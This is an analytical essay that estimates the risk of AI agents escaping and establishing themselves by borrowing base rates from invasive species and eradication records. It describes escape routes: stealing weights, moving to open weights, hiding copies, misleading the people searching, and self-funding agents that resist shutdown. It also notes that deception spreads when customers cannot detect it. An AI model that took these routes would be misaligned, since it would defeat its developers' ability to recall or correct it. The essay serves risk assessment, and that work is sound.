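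The spread of deceptive AI agents depends heavily on whether customers can detect the deception. Suppose that 1% of agents are deceptive, and that undetected deception makes an agent spread 10% faster than the others in each generation. After 48 generations, about half of all agents will be deceptive. If customers can spot deception and deceptive agents spread 10% more slowly, their share falls to less than 0.01% over the same period. Hendrycks' conclusion is therefore most plausible for faults that buyers can't see. His example of good regulation is commercial aviation, an industry in which failures are hard to hide. He reports that US deaths fell by 95% in twenty years.

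His definition of selfishness also weakens the conclusion, because it includes agents that aren't misaligned. An AI that takes over a task and leaves a person without a job counts as selfish, even if it does exactly what its owner wants.

Boudry and Friederich agree with the other side that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they went feral and reproduced without supervision. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry reports that the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. The three warn that AI able to evolve could be dangerous long before it reaches human intelligence. Boudry thinks the ecosystem scenario is further away than they suggest.

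These arguments affect different steps in the chain from introduction to harm. Human selection lowers the chance that a population of agents establishes. If one does establish, natural selection will favour the agents that best avoid removal, which raises the chance of harm.

### Spread that people want

AI can be widespread without having escaped, like a popular garden plant. But deliberate spread makes establishment more likely if agents do escape, because it supplies large numbers and repeated releases. It also makes an escape harder to notice. Suppose that customers are running a million authorised agents and add 5% a month, while a hidden population of 1,000 doubles every month. In the first month, the customers add 50,000 agents and the hidden population adds 1,000. The hidden population does not add more than the customers do until the eighth month, so a count of all running agents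 would reveal little before then. Stray cats are similarly hard to count where people let their pets roam.

A firm that sells access to a model has a commercial reason to prevent escapes, because it earns nothing from copies that run without its permission. Seed companies have a similar interest in hybrid maize, which yields less when farmers replant the seed they harvest, so most farmers buy new seed each year. The incentive is weaker for developers who publish their models' weights, since they have already given up control over who runs them. Deliberate spread probably still raises the chance that an unauthorised population will start, but nobody has measured by how much.

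### Dependence on chips, power and accounts

A toad can find its own food, but an AI agent needs chips and electricity, which people supply, and usually an account that somebody pays for. Most agents that use a company's hosted model are programs that send requests to the company's computers, where the weights stay. Such an agent could copy its program to a stolen server, but the copy would stop working when the company closed the account. To keep running without the company, the agent would have to steal the weights or switch to a model whose weights are public.

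The nearest biological case is a tropical insect in a heated greenhouse in a cold country. It may breed there for years, but it dies out when the owner turns off the heating. An establishment rate based on species that can live outdoors would be much too high for this insect.

People can withdraw support only if they know where it is going and are willing to stop it. Hu and Fangting imagine self-funding agents that have no owner. Nobody corrects these agents, so their behaviour drifts towards whatever keeps them earning. Hu and Fangting suggest cutting them off by having websites delist them, currency issuers freeze their money and data services refuse their requests.

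They doubt that anyone could switch such agents off directly, because the blockchains they run on have no central operator. In 2016, the people running the Ethereum blockchain had to make a disputed change to the whole network to halt one faulty program, The DAO. So a program on a blockchain can be stopped if enough of those people agree. The network also depends on physical machines that have owners and need electricity.

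Those owners may not want to stop it. Hendrycks expects agents to become so embedded in power grids, finance and people's private lives that switching them off would be very disruptive. People also protect some introduced animals that they value. The United States protects mustangs, which are feral horses, as part of its heritage, but treats feral pigs as pests.

Dependence is therefore a strong reason to lower the rate for agents that use hosted models. It is a weaker reason for agents that run on public or stolen weights, and weakest for any that can pay their own running costs.

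### What the eradication record shows

When an alien species has established, people can still try to remove it. The best-known figure for their success is the 88% that Spatz and colleagues report for islands. Although both they and Roy and colleagues quote it alongside the total of 1,550 attempts, the 88% covers only 1,227 of them. It leaves out 167 cases in which the animals later returned, and another 156 that the study counts as neither successes nor failures. Including them gives lower rates:

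| Attempts included | Successes | Attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes and failures only | 1,081 | 1,227 | 88% |
| Also cases in which the animals returned | 1,081 | 1,394 | 78% |
| All attempts | 1,081 | 1,550 | 70% |

The 88% is the better figure for how often the methods work, while the 78% is closer to how often an island stays clear. For rats, which often swim or stow away to nearby islands, the rate falls from 88% to 72% when a return counts as a failure.

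Even these figures are probably too high for a typical invasion. Spatz and colleagues note that people under-report failures, and conservation agencies tend to choose islands where they expect to succeed. Half of the successful rat eradications were on islands of roughly 10 hectares or less. The success rate was 82% on inhabited islands, and 73% for mice across all islands.

Eradication has a far worse record on the mainland, though Roy and colleagues give no percentage to compare with the 88%. They describe eradication in the sea as almost impossible. Boudry points out that after centuries of effort people have eradicated only one human disease, smallpox.

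### Recalling a model

A developer can stop a hosted model everywhere by switching it off on the developer's own computers, which no one can do to a species. On technical grounds, recalling a hosted model should therefore succeed more often than eradicating a species, even from a small island.

Recall can fail if the developer detects the problem too late or is unwilling to shut the system down. OpenAI noticed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after the attack had ended, when a shutdown could not undo the damage. A developer may also hesitate to switch off a product that thousands of businesses rely on. Recall mainly shortens the harm, and prevents it only if the developer shuts the agents down before they act.

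Nobody can recall open weights in this way. Downloaded copies can sit unused and be run later, much as weed seeds can lie in the soil for decades and sprout after ploughing. A company could also remove every unauthorised agent from its network and find a month later that new ones had arrived from outside, as rats can return to a cleared island from a neighbouring one.

People could still end an active population without destroying every stored copy if they kept finding and stopping the agents that are running. This is closer to controlling a mainland pest than to eradicating one, and the work has no obvious end.

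The average success rate for recall would depend mostly on the hardest cases. Suppose half of all escaped populations use hosted models and half use open or stolen weights, and people eliminate 95% of the first group but only 20% of the second. About 43% of all populations would survive, and 94% of the survivors would use open or stolen weights. Eliminating every population on hosted models would only lower the overall survival rate to 40%.

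### Planning and speed

An AI agent could hide copies of itself before a search begins or mislead the people searching, whereas a spreading species doesn't know that anyone is trying to stop it. Hendrycks draws the same contrast with a nuclear accident, in which radiation may spread but doesn't work out how to defeat the clean-up. In the last stage of Hu and Fangting's fiction, an agent hires people to pass identity checks for it and so becomes its own legal heir.

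Some organisms adapt to control. Rats that survive a dose of poison learn to avoid the bait, and bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics. People have still removed rats from hundreds of islands, so a limited ability to learn doesn't make removal hopeless. An agent that understood the whole eradication plan would be harder to remove than any rat, and no recorded eradication has involved such an agent.

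Speed matters because removal has to keep up with growth. If a population multiplies by g between one round of removal and the next, it shrinks only if each round removes more than

1 − 1/g

of it. For a population that triples between annual hunts, the share is 67%. For software that doubles every hour, a daily search would have to remove all but about one copy in 17 million. An automatic search every hour would need to remove only a little over half. Fast copying is therefore most dangerous when people respond slowly, and defenders can use software too.

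Agents can't keep doubling every hour for long, because each copy needs a computer. A small program copies itself in seconds, but the weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes and need specialised chips to run at a useful speed. These chips are much scarcer than ordinary computers.

Hendrycks also expects AI to evolve quickly, since many generations could pass in the time it takes to raise one human child. But exact copies don't evolve. Boudry and Friederich give the example of computer viruses, most of which multiply without any variation for selection to act on. Exact copies also share the same weaknesses. Hendrycks recognises this and suggests that a successful agent would produce varied successors. To do that, an agent would have to redesign itself, which is much harder than copying a file.

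For now, most improvement comes from developers, who release new versions every few months. They can correct faults between versions, but they also make agents more capable. Anthropic's leading models became much better at self-replication in only a year. No species has changed that much so quickly, so an old record becomes less useful much faster for AI than for an invasive species.

### Direction and support

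These differences affect one another, so a forecaster shouldn't multiply together a separate discount for each. For example, an agent that plans well could steal weights to escape its dependence on a hosted model, and the developer could then no longer recall it.

| Difference from a species | Effect on the borrowed rate | Closest biological case | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers train AI to be useful and obedient | Lowers establishment and harm | Domesticated plants and animals | Moderate for ordinary agents, weak for misaligned ones |
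| Competition may favour selfish agents | Raises harm, mainly after agents escape human control | Feral animals | Weak while people choose which agents to copy, stronger if agents control their own copying |
| People spread AI deliberately | Raises establishment and makes escapes harder to notice | Pets and garden plants | Good for species, unmeasured for AI |
| AI depends on chips, power and accounts | Lowers establishment | Tropical insects in heated greenhouses | Strong for hosted models, weaker for open or stolen weights |
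| Developers can switch off hosted models | Shortens harm and sometimes prevents it | Eradication on small islands | Strong if the developer detects the problem and acts |
| Nobody can recall open weights | Removes most of the reduction from recall | Weeds with long-lived seeds | Strong |
| Agents can plan | Raises establishment, spread and harm | Rats that avoid bait | Moderate for single incidents, none yet for lasting populations |
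| Agents can copy themselves quickly | Raises spread and leaves less time to respond | Fast-spreading diseases | Strong for small programs, weaker for large models |

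## What probability the species data give for AI

Few people have used data on species to estimate the probability of harm from misaligned AI, and nobody seems to have applied the tens rule. The most detailed attempt groups invasive mammals with humans and other apes, and its result depends almost entirely on the humans.

### Invasive mammals in a class with humans

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) estimates the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly an AI more capable than people at almost everything, will cause human extinction by 2070. He combines several reference classes and gives most weight to "relatively superintelligent" species (humans, great apes, primates and invasive mammals). He includes invasive mammals because they suddenly bring new abilities into an ecosystem, even if they are no cleverer than the animals they meet.

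The class contains seventeen estimates of how likely a newcomer is to drive another species extinct. The newcomer stands for AI, and the species it meets stands for humanity. These six show how the figures vary:

| Newcomer | Species at risk | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Very large animals | 50% |
| An average great ape | Very large animals | 6.25% |
| An average primate | Very large animals | 0.11% |
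| One introduced mammal predator | A given island bird | 0.58% |
| One introduced mammal herbivore | A given island bird | 0% |
| One invasive mammal, eventually | Species in general | 0.31% |

Freitas-Groff took the bird figures from a 2004 paper by Blackburn and other biologists. The 0.58% is the chance that one predator species wipes out one particular bird species, which is much lower than the chance that it wipes out at least one. On an island with 20 native bird species, it would imply about an 11% chance of at least one extinction, if the species' fates were independent. The 0.58% is the better match for a question about human extinction, because humanity is a single species.

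Freitas-Groff gets the figures for apes and primates by dividing the 50% figure for humans by 8, the number of great ape species, and by 450, the number of primate species. He divides because, as far as he knows, humans are the only primates that have driven other species extinct. Each result is therefore an average for a group in which one species caused all the extinctions. He also cites a related point from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

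The division makes sense if we know only that AI will be more intelligent than what came before. But Freitas-Groff is estimating the risk from an AI that surpasses people in general intelligence, and humans are the only ape with a comparable lead over other animals. Expecting such a lead is a reason to use the undivided 50%. The choice of divisor alone can change the estimate 450-fold.

The invasive mammals hardly affect the result. A simple average of the seventeen estimates is about 12%, close to the 11% that Freitas-Groff gets after giving less weight to estimates that largely repeat one another. The four undivided human figures account for 82% of the simple average, while the three for invasive mammals, which average 0.3%, account for less than 0.5% of it.

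These figures cover the newcomer's whole existence, so Freitas-Groff converts them to fifty years by combining two assumptions about AI's speed. If AI works at the speed of a biological species, he counts none of the damage from humans, which took thousands of years, and only part of the damage from invasive mammals, which he spreads over 200 years. If AI's speed depends on the amount of computation, he counts all the damage from both.

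For the class over fifty years, he gets an arithmetic mean of 6.69% and a geometric mean, calculated from the odds, of 0.52%. A few high estimates can dominate an arithmetic mean. For example, the arithmetic mean of 50% and 0.1% is 25%, while their geometric mean is about 3%. The body of his document gives the fifty-year means as 8.24% and 0.91%. He describes the work as rough, and this discrepancy matters less than the choice of mean.

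His other classes give very different fifty-year figures:

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively superintelligent species | 6.69% | 0.52% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.29% | 0.06% |
| Incidents with existing AI systems | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

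Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of extinction range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the classes, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. He has no firm view on whether the species figures are too high or too low for AI, but leans slightly towards too low because an AI's absolute intelligence may matter as well as its lead over people. However, he notes that people may get to design the AI, whereas mammoths had no control over what humans were like.

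### Borrowing the features of invaders

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt (2023) also studied extinctions, but he used them to identify what dangerous newcomers have in common and took his numbers from human history. Since 1500, eleven wars, famines and epidemics have each killed at least 1% of the world's people within a decade, or about one every fifty years. Events that kill 10% are about a tenth as common, which gives a 5% chance of one in the next 25 years.

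He uses the extinctions to explain why most predators don't wipe out their prey. Prey evolve defences, and predators starve when prey become scarce. A predator usually causes an extinction only if its prey has had no chance to adapt and the predator has other food. Humans met both conditions, and could also coordinate and use tools.

Steinhardt argues that AI shares several of these features, since it can copy itself, adapt quickly and perhaps coordinate in very large groups, and people have not adapted to it. He expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5%. The 10 points are his own judgement, not a calculation from any rate of invasion or extinction.

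Steinhardt's account of extinction depends partly on whether a predator has other food, but his list of AI's dangerous features leaves this out. An AI that relies on people to make its chips and run its power stations would endanger itself by destroying them, like a predator with only one kind of prey. By his account, the risk should therefore be lower while AI depends on people and rise if that dependence ends.

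Other writers have compared AI to an invasive species or, like Crawley and Tanaka and Geist and colleagues, used the mathematics of ecology, but they have not used the record of past introductions. Hendrycks describes a dangerous AI as selfish or like an invasive species, whereas older accounts described it as an "idiot savant". TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports a warning from evolutionary biologists that imperfect controls on AI's reproduction would favour the systems best at escaping them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria, but the article gives no rate.

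### An estimate from three groups

The rates for introduced species can still be combined into an estimate for AI. Let one release be one model version in one setting, and let severe harm be the counterpart of the worst outcomes on record for species. Then

P(severe harm) = P(establishment) × P(harm | establishment) × P(severe harm | harm)

The formula has no separate term for spread because the harm rates taken from the species data are already shares of established species. It also leaves out harm that an agent does without becoming established, which may well be the more common kind for AI.

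The rates come from three sources. The tens rule gives 10% for each of the first two steps but has no figure for severity, so the estimate uses one for alien birds, where 14% of the harmful species caused an irreversible local extinction. Ornamental plants introduced to Hawaii long ago have figures for all three steps, if being on the state's list of noxious weeds counts as severe harm. For vertebrates, the 50% establishment rate comes from Europe and North America, and both rates of harm come from birds.

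| | Tens rule | Old ornamentals in Hawaii | Vertebrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establishes | 10% | 31% | 50% |
| Does harm, if established | 10% | 36% | 9% |
| Does severe harm, if harmful | 14% | 24% | 14% |
| Severe harm per release | 0.14% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| At least one case in 30 releases | 4% | 56% | 17% |

The last row assumes that the releases are independent. Plants have the highest values there even though they establish less often than vertebrates, because an established plant is four times as likely to count as harmful. Part of that difference comes from how harm is defined, since a garden plant can become a weed without reducing any native population.

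The Hawaiian rate starts from plants in cultivation, which correspond to most AI products, while the other two rates start from species already in the wild. The tens rule suggests that a tenth of imported species reach the wild. If only a tenth of model versions likewise ever ran without authorisation, the results for the tens rule and for vertebrates would be ten times lower.

### Allowing for AI's own record

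Nobody has documented an established population of AI agents, and that is evidence too. If each release has a chance p of establishing, the chance that n independent releases all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 30 releases, an invented but plausible number, the upper limit is about 10%. Thirty failures in a row would be very unlikely if the establishment rate were 50%, or even 31%. At the tens rule's rate of 10%, they would happen about 4% of the time, so that rate is borderline.

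The lag between introduction and establishment weakens this evidence considerably. Among Hawaii's newer plants, 4.4% had naturalised, about a seventh of the 31% among the older ones. If only a seventh of eventual AI establishments would likewise be visible by now, 30 releases provide about as much evidence as four, and the upper limit rises to roughly 70%, which is high enough to include even the vertebrate rate. The lag is probably much shorter for software than for plants. Once a developer withdraws a hosted version, it can establish later only if somebody has kept a copy of its weights, a limit that doesn't apply to versions with published weights.

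The evidence is also weaker because some of the versions are related. If the 30 versions amount to only five independent trials, one for each model family, the exact upper limit is 45%.

How far the record should pull down a borrowed rate depends on how much we trust that rate. A simple method is to treat it as though it were worth k releases of AI. After n releases with no establishment,

updated rate = borrowed rate × k / (k + n)

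Suppose the species data carry as much weight as 10 releases, and half of all eventual establishments would have been detected by now. The 30 releases then count as 15, and the multiplier is 10/(10 + 15), or 0.4. Both the weight of 10 and the detected share of one half are guesses.

The other adjustment is for testing before release. Most species in the three groups arrived without any screening, so their rates need the discount suggested for AI tests. It multiplies the odds at the step from establishment to harm by 5/9, or about 0.56. With both adjustments, the estimates become:

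| | Tens rule | Old ornamentals in Hawaii | Vertebrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establishes | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| Does harm, if established | 5.8% | 24% | 5.2% |
| Does severe harm, if harmful | 14% | 24% | 14% |
| Severe harm per release | 0.03% | 0.7% | 0.15% |
| At least one case in the next 30 releases | 1% | 19% | 4% |

The range from 1% to 19% reflects only the choice of group. It does not account for the uncertainty in each rate or the possibility that AI agents resemble none of the three groups.

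### Which choices move the answer most

| Choice | Alternatives | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Establishment or severe harm, for vertebrates | 80-fold |
| Unit of introduction | 5 model families or 120 versions in separate settings | 24-fold in the expected number of cases |
| Comparison group | Tens rule or Hawaiian ornamentals | 19-fold |
| Trust in the species data | Worth 1 release of AI or 100 | 14-fold |
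| Starting point | Every version runs without authorisation, or a tenth do | 10-fold |
| Lag | All eventual establishments visible so far, or a seventh | 3-fold |
| Testing | No discount or the suggested one | less than 2-fold |

The probability depends most on which outcome is being estimated. Two people who agree on every rate could still report 50% and 0.6% if one was asked about establishment and the other about severe harm. The remaining rows reflect real disagreements about how to use the evidence, and the largest are over which unit to count and which comparison group to use. Better data on alien species would not settle these two disagreements, because both depend on what an AI agent resembles.

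### The missing step to catastrophe

The worst outcome these rates measure is the irreversible loss of a native species from one place, or a plant's entry on a state's list of noxious weeds. The counterpart for AI might be the permanent loss of a company or a public service. Extending the chain of probabilities to human extinction would also require the chance of a worldwide catastrophe given severe harm, which the counts of introduced species don't provide.

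Freitas-Groff's bird figures are extinction rates, but they don't fill the gap because they describe island birds, many with small populations, nowhere else to live and no experience of mammal predators. Humans number more than eight billion, live on several continents, and can recognise a threat, discuss it and organise against it. Steinhardt similarly argues that new predators mostly endanger island species, because mainland species have met enough predators to develop strong defences.

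An argument for catastrophe therefore has to rest on something other than the species data. It would have to show that AI agents could overpower organised human resistance, would have a reason to, and could manage without the people who now keep them running. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* describes one common argument, which appeals to humans' dominance over other species and attributes it to intelligence. Carlsmith, who wrote the paper, calls this argument suggestive but far from airtight. It relies on the history of one exceptional species, and the average record of introduced species gives it little support.

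### Objections to any such number

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no valid reference class exists for human extinction caused by AI. They write that a base rate is reliable to the extent that the process behind the past cases resembles the process behind the new one. Coin tosses are the easiest case. Insurers' estimates of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which past data they use, which is accurate enough for their purposes. The probability that a country will leave a currency union is harder to estimate, and the probability of extinction from AI is much harder still. Narayanan and Kapoor list animal extinction among the failed attempts at a reference class, because it provides no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

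Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone could check such a forecast. They calculate that if two forecasters knew the true probability of every event, but one never gave a figure below 1%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show under a common scoring rule that the other was better. The estimates above are also hard to check. Ruling out a 0.7% rate of severe harm would take more than 400 independent releases without a case, and ruling out 0.03% would take more than 9,000.

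Their conclusion is narrower than their title may suggest. They oppose a government using such forecasts to restrict people's freedom, for instance by banning the release of open models, when reasonable people could reject the basis for the numbers. They don't object to the forecasts as academic work or as an aid to private decisions, and they call the lack of a reference class a matter of degree. Their argument doesn't support a confident forecast of safety, because an unreliable estimate is not evidence that the risk is low.

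Another objection is that people can choose comparisons that suit their views. Someone who fears AI can compare it to rats on an island, and someone who doesn't can compare it to guide dogs. Either comparison may help explain a view, but neither is evidence for it. A comparison can support a probability only if it includes every relevant case, whatever the outcome. Counts of introduced species do fairly well by this standard, because they include harmless species and many that failed to establish. But the choice of alien species over domestic animals or computer software could still be criticized as selective.

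Freitas-Groff replies that a reference class should be only a starting point for discussion. He cites forecasting research in which people did better when they started with a base rate and then adjusted it. He also addresses the complaint that each side will simply pick the class it likes. Some classes are more plausible than others, he argues, and comparing them shows what a person has to believe to reach a high or a low figure. In his results, the more weight people give to humans' effect on other animals, the more they should worry about AI.

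His reply answers the objection that no class fits perfectly, since none ever does. It is less convincing when there is little evidence for adjusting the starting estimate. A poor starting estimate still largely determines the answer after a handful of observations, though hundreds would outweigh it. In the formula above, k measures trust in the species data. Someone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would set k close to zero, so the species data would contribute almost nothing.

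The right value of k probably depends on the outcome. It should be higher for establishment, which depends on mechanisms that species and software share, such as the balance between gains and losses, and which investigators can check by counting running agents. Each new release also adds evidence, so the error from a bad starting figure would not last long. Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts of events that people can define clearly and check within a few years, and establishment could be one of them. The borrowed rates of severe harm are a much weaker guide, because a bird's extinction and a weed's legal status have only a loose connection with anything an AI agent might do.
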